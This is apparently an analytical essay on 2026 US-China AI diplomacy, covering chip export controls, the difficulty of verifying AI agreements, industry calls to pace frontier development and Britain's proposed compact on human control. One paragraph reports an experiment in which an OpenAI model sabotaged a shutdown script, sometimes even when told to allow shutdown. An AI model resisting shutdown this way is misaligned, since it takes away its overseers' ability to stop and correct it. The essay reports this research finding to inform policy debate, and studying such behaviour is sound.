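China's treatment of American chips suggests that its leaders are planning for a long competition. After Washington licensed the H200, Chinese customs blocked the shipments. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build their own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind in making them. If Chinese leaders believed that the next year or two would permanently settle the balance of power, they would have a strong reason to buy every good chip they could. Refusing the chips makes more sense if they expect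 to still be competing when Chinese manufacturers have caught up. They might also have feared that the chips contained hidden controls, or that Washington would cut off supplies once Chinese companies relied on them.

Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download. This suggests that Beijing doesn't think sole possession of the best AI brings lasting dominance, though a country that is behind gives up less by publishing, since the leader already has something better. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China releases models openly to undermine the business of leading American companies. Even on their account, Beijing is competing for markets and influence, which a country can lose and later regain.

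Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators claim Washington asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world. If Chinese officials share this view, they might be less willing to accept limits now because they would expect to bargain from a stronger position later.

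Leaders may still privately believe that AI will be decisive. Stalin belittled the atomic bomb in public while spending heavily to build one. A government that thinks it is behind has good reason to describe AI as something for every country to share, and only internal records would show whether its leaders believe what they say.

### The argument that China gains by slowing others

Dodge and Hochberg think Chinese calls for cooperation are a way to catch up. They argue that China knows it is behind in the most advanced models and in the hardware to run them, and that "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage". In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, but the Communist Party could let Chinese developers ignore it. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms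 control agreements as past examples.

The argument depends on nobody being able to catch the cheating. Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible with a hostile government. They write that the same AI model can draft a legal brief and help with a phishing campaign hours later, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use a model, but a much weaker one to limits on the number of chips or the size of training runs.

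Dodge and Hochberg reject those limits too, arguing that computing power, model weights and engineering talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they want the United States and its allies to use export restrictions to control nearly all the same things, including chips already in use abroad. To enforce those restrictions, officials would have to know where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg concede that current enforcement is poor. They mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over the destination of servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought to use such chips through cloud services. If American officials cannot track chips from outside China, inspections inside China would give them information they now lack.

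A government that wanted an agreement only to slow its rival would likely prefer promises that nobody can check and resist inspections. Washington could test China's intentions by offering a modest limit with strict inspections in both countries. China might have other reasons to keep inspectors out, so a refusal would not settle the question, but acceptance would be hard to explain if Beijing only wanted to cheat. No such offer appears in the public record of the 2026 talks.

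Dodge and Hochberg take loss of control seriously. They cite a Palisade Research experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that it is extremely important to find a way to control the spread of advanced AI. But they think the United States should do this alone, by denying the technology to its adversaries and moving as fast as possible itself. The fear of losing control can therefore lead people to favour either an agreement or, if they trust one country to handle the technology, letting that country keep it to itself.

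They cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and chipmaking tools could last another five to ten years. Someone who expects the advantage to end could use the same estimates to argue that the United States should negotiate an agreement before then, while it has more bargaining power.

### How chip restrictions affect a future inspection deal

China objects that American export controls hold back its companies, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Xi made loosening them one of his main requests in Washington. Other governments share the complaint. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new AI organisation, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

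These objections matter for verification because a chip count could expose China's shortages and suppliers. The restrictions of 16 November probably made honest declarations riskier for Beijing, since they gave Chinese companies more to hide. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that inspectors checking a safety agreement would also help enforce the export controls.

Chips could also help the two sides reach a deal. The United States could offer China better chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that use them, making chips the reward for restraint in Coe and Vaynman's model. Because trade negotiators coordinate the AI talks, the same officials could discuss both chips and AI. But the offer would be worth less if China keeps refusing American chips, and it would speed up Chinese AI, which the export controls are meant to prevent. In November the United States moved away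 from such an offer.

### Calls from inside the AI industry to slow down

People who build advanced AI changed their public arguments faster in 2026 than the American or Chinese government did. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" the development of AI by other AI systems. Such tools would probably need some form of verification, because no country could otherwise know whether the others were keeping to the pace.

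In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company had also slowed some of its work. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report from December 2026, also reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call.

Amodei went further at the UN Security Council on 23 September, proposing that governments begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global system for warning of incidents. Washington and Beijing have started with the last step, probably because a warning channel requires neither limits nor inspections.

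Amodei's position shows that someone can believe in a decisive lead and still want verification. In 2024 he called for democracies to seek military superiority through AI. When he announced the slowdown two years later, he still warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. He seems to value an AI lead as much as before but to give more weight to the danger of racing for it. Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing is meant to produce this change of mind.

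In November Amodei set out proposals for American law in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The proposed rules would apply only in the United States, but they would give the government experience in monitoring AI development that it could later use in negotiations.

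David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the extensive testing and verification requirements that Amodei and Altman want. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries would be a greater danger than powerful AI itself. When OpenAI's models attacked his company, his staff could not use closed American models for defence because of those models' safeguards, so they used an open Chinese model.

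The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to examine their proposals closely, but it does not make their warnings false. A slowdown also hurts the companies that adopt it. The employees who signed the July letter may have less to gain from shutting out competitors than their employers do, although many probably own shares. Sacks's response matters mainly because it shows how an official can dismiss the case for slowing down without reconsidering how dangerous a race would be.

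### What has changed in government policy

The timing suggests that the industry's appeals did not start the talks between the two governments. Trump and Xi agreed to hold them in May, two months before the employees' letter and four months before Amodei's slowdown. Bessent proposed the incident channel to He Lifeng before Amodei asked the Security Council for something similar. Several company heads travelled with Trump to Beijing and attended the state dinner for Xi in Washington, so they may have influenced officials privately.

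Fear of cyberattacks is a more likely cause. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about thirty targets, roughly four of them successfully. In April 2026, five weeks before the Beijing summit, the company announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Both governments could see a reason to warn each other about AI incidents without changing their minds about who would win the race.

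The United States has therefore become more willing to talk with China about AI, but hardly more willing to accept limits. It now has a dialogue with China and says the two countries share a commitment on military decisions. It still opposes international oversight of AI, and its chip restrictions are tighter than they were before the Shenzhen summit. China has moved from proposing a global organisation to running one and has agreed to direct talks with the United States, but it has not publicly offered to open its own data centres to inspectors. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for global competition.

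Britain has proposed more than either the United States or China. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would agree to keep humans in control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents and include independent checks. Britain has little prospect of winning a race for the most advanced AI, so it gives up less by supporting such checks than the United States or China would. Its proposal is therefore weak evidence of what a country that could win the race would accept.

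Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce. The White House said in September that it would ask the other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Britain plans to seek agreement on the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027, so the United States and China may then have to state whether they would accept independent checks.
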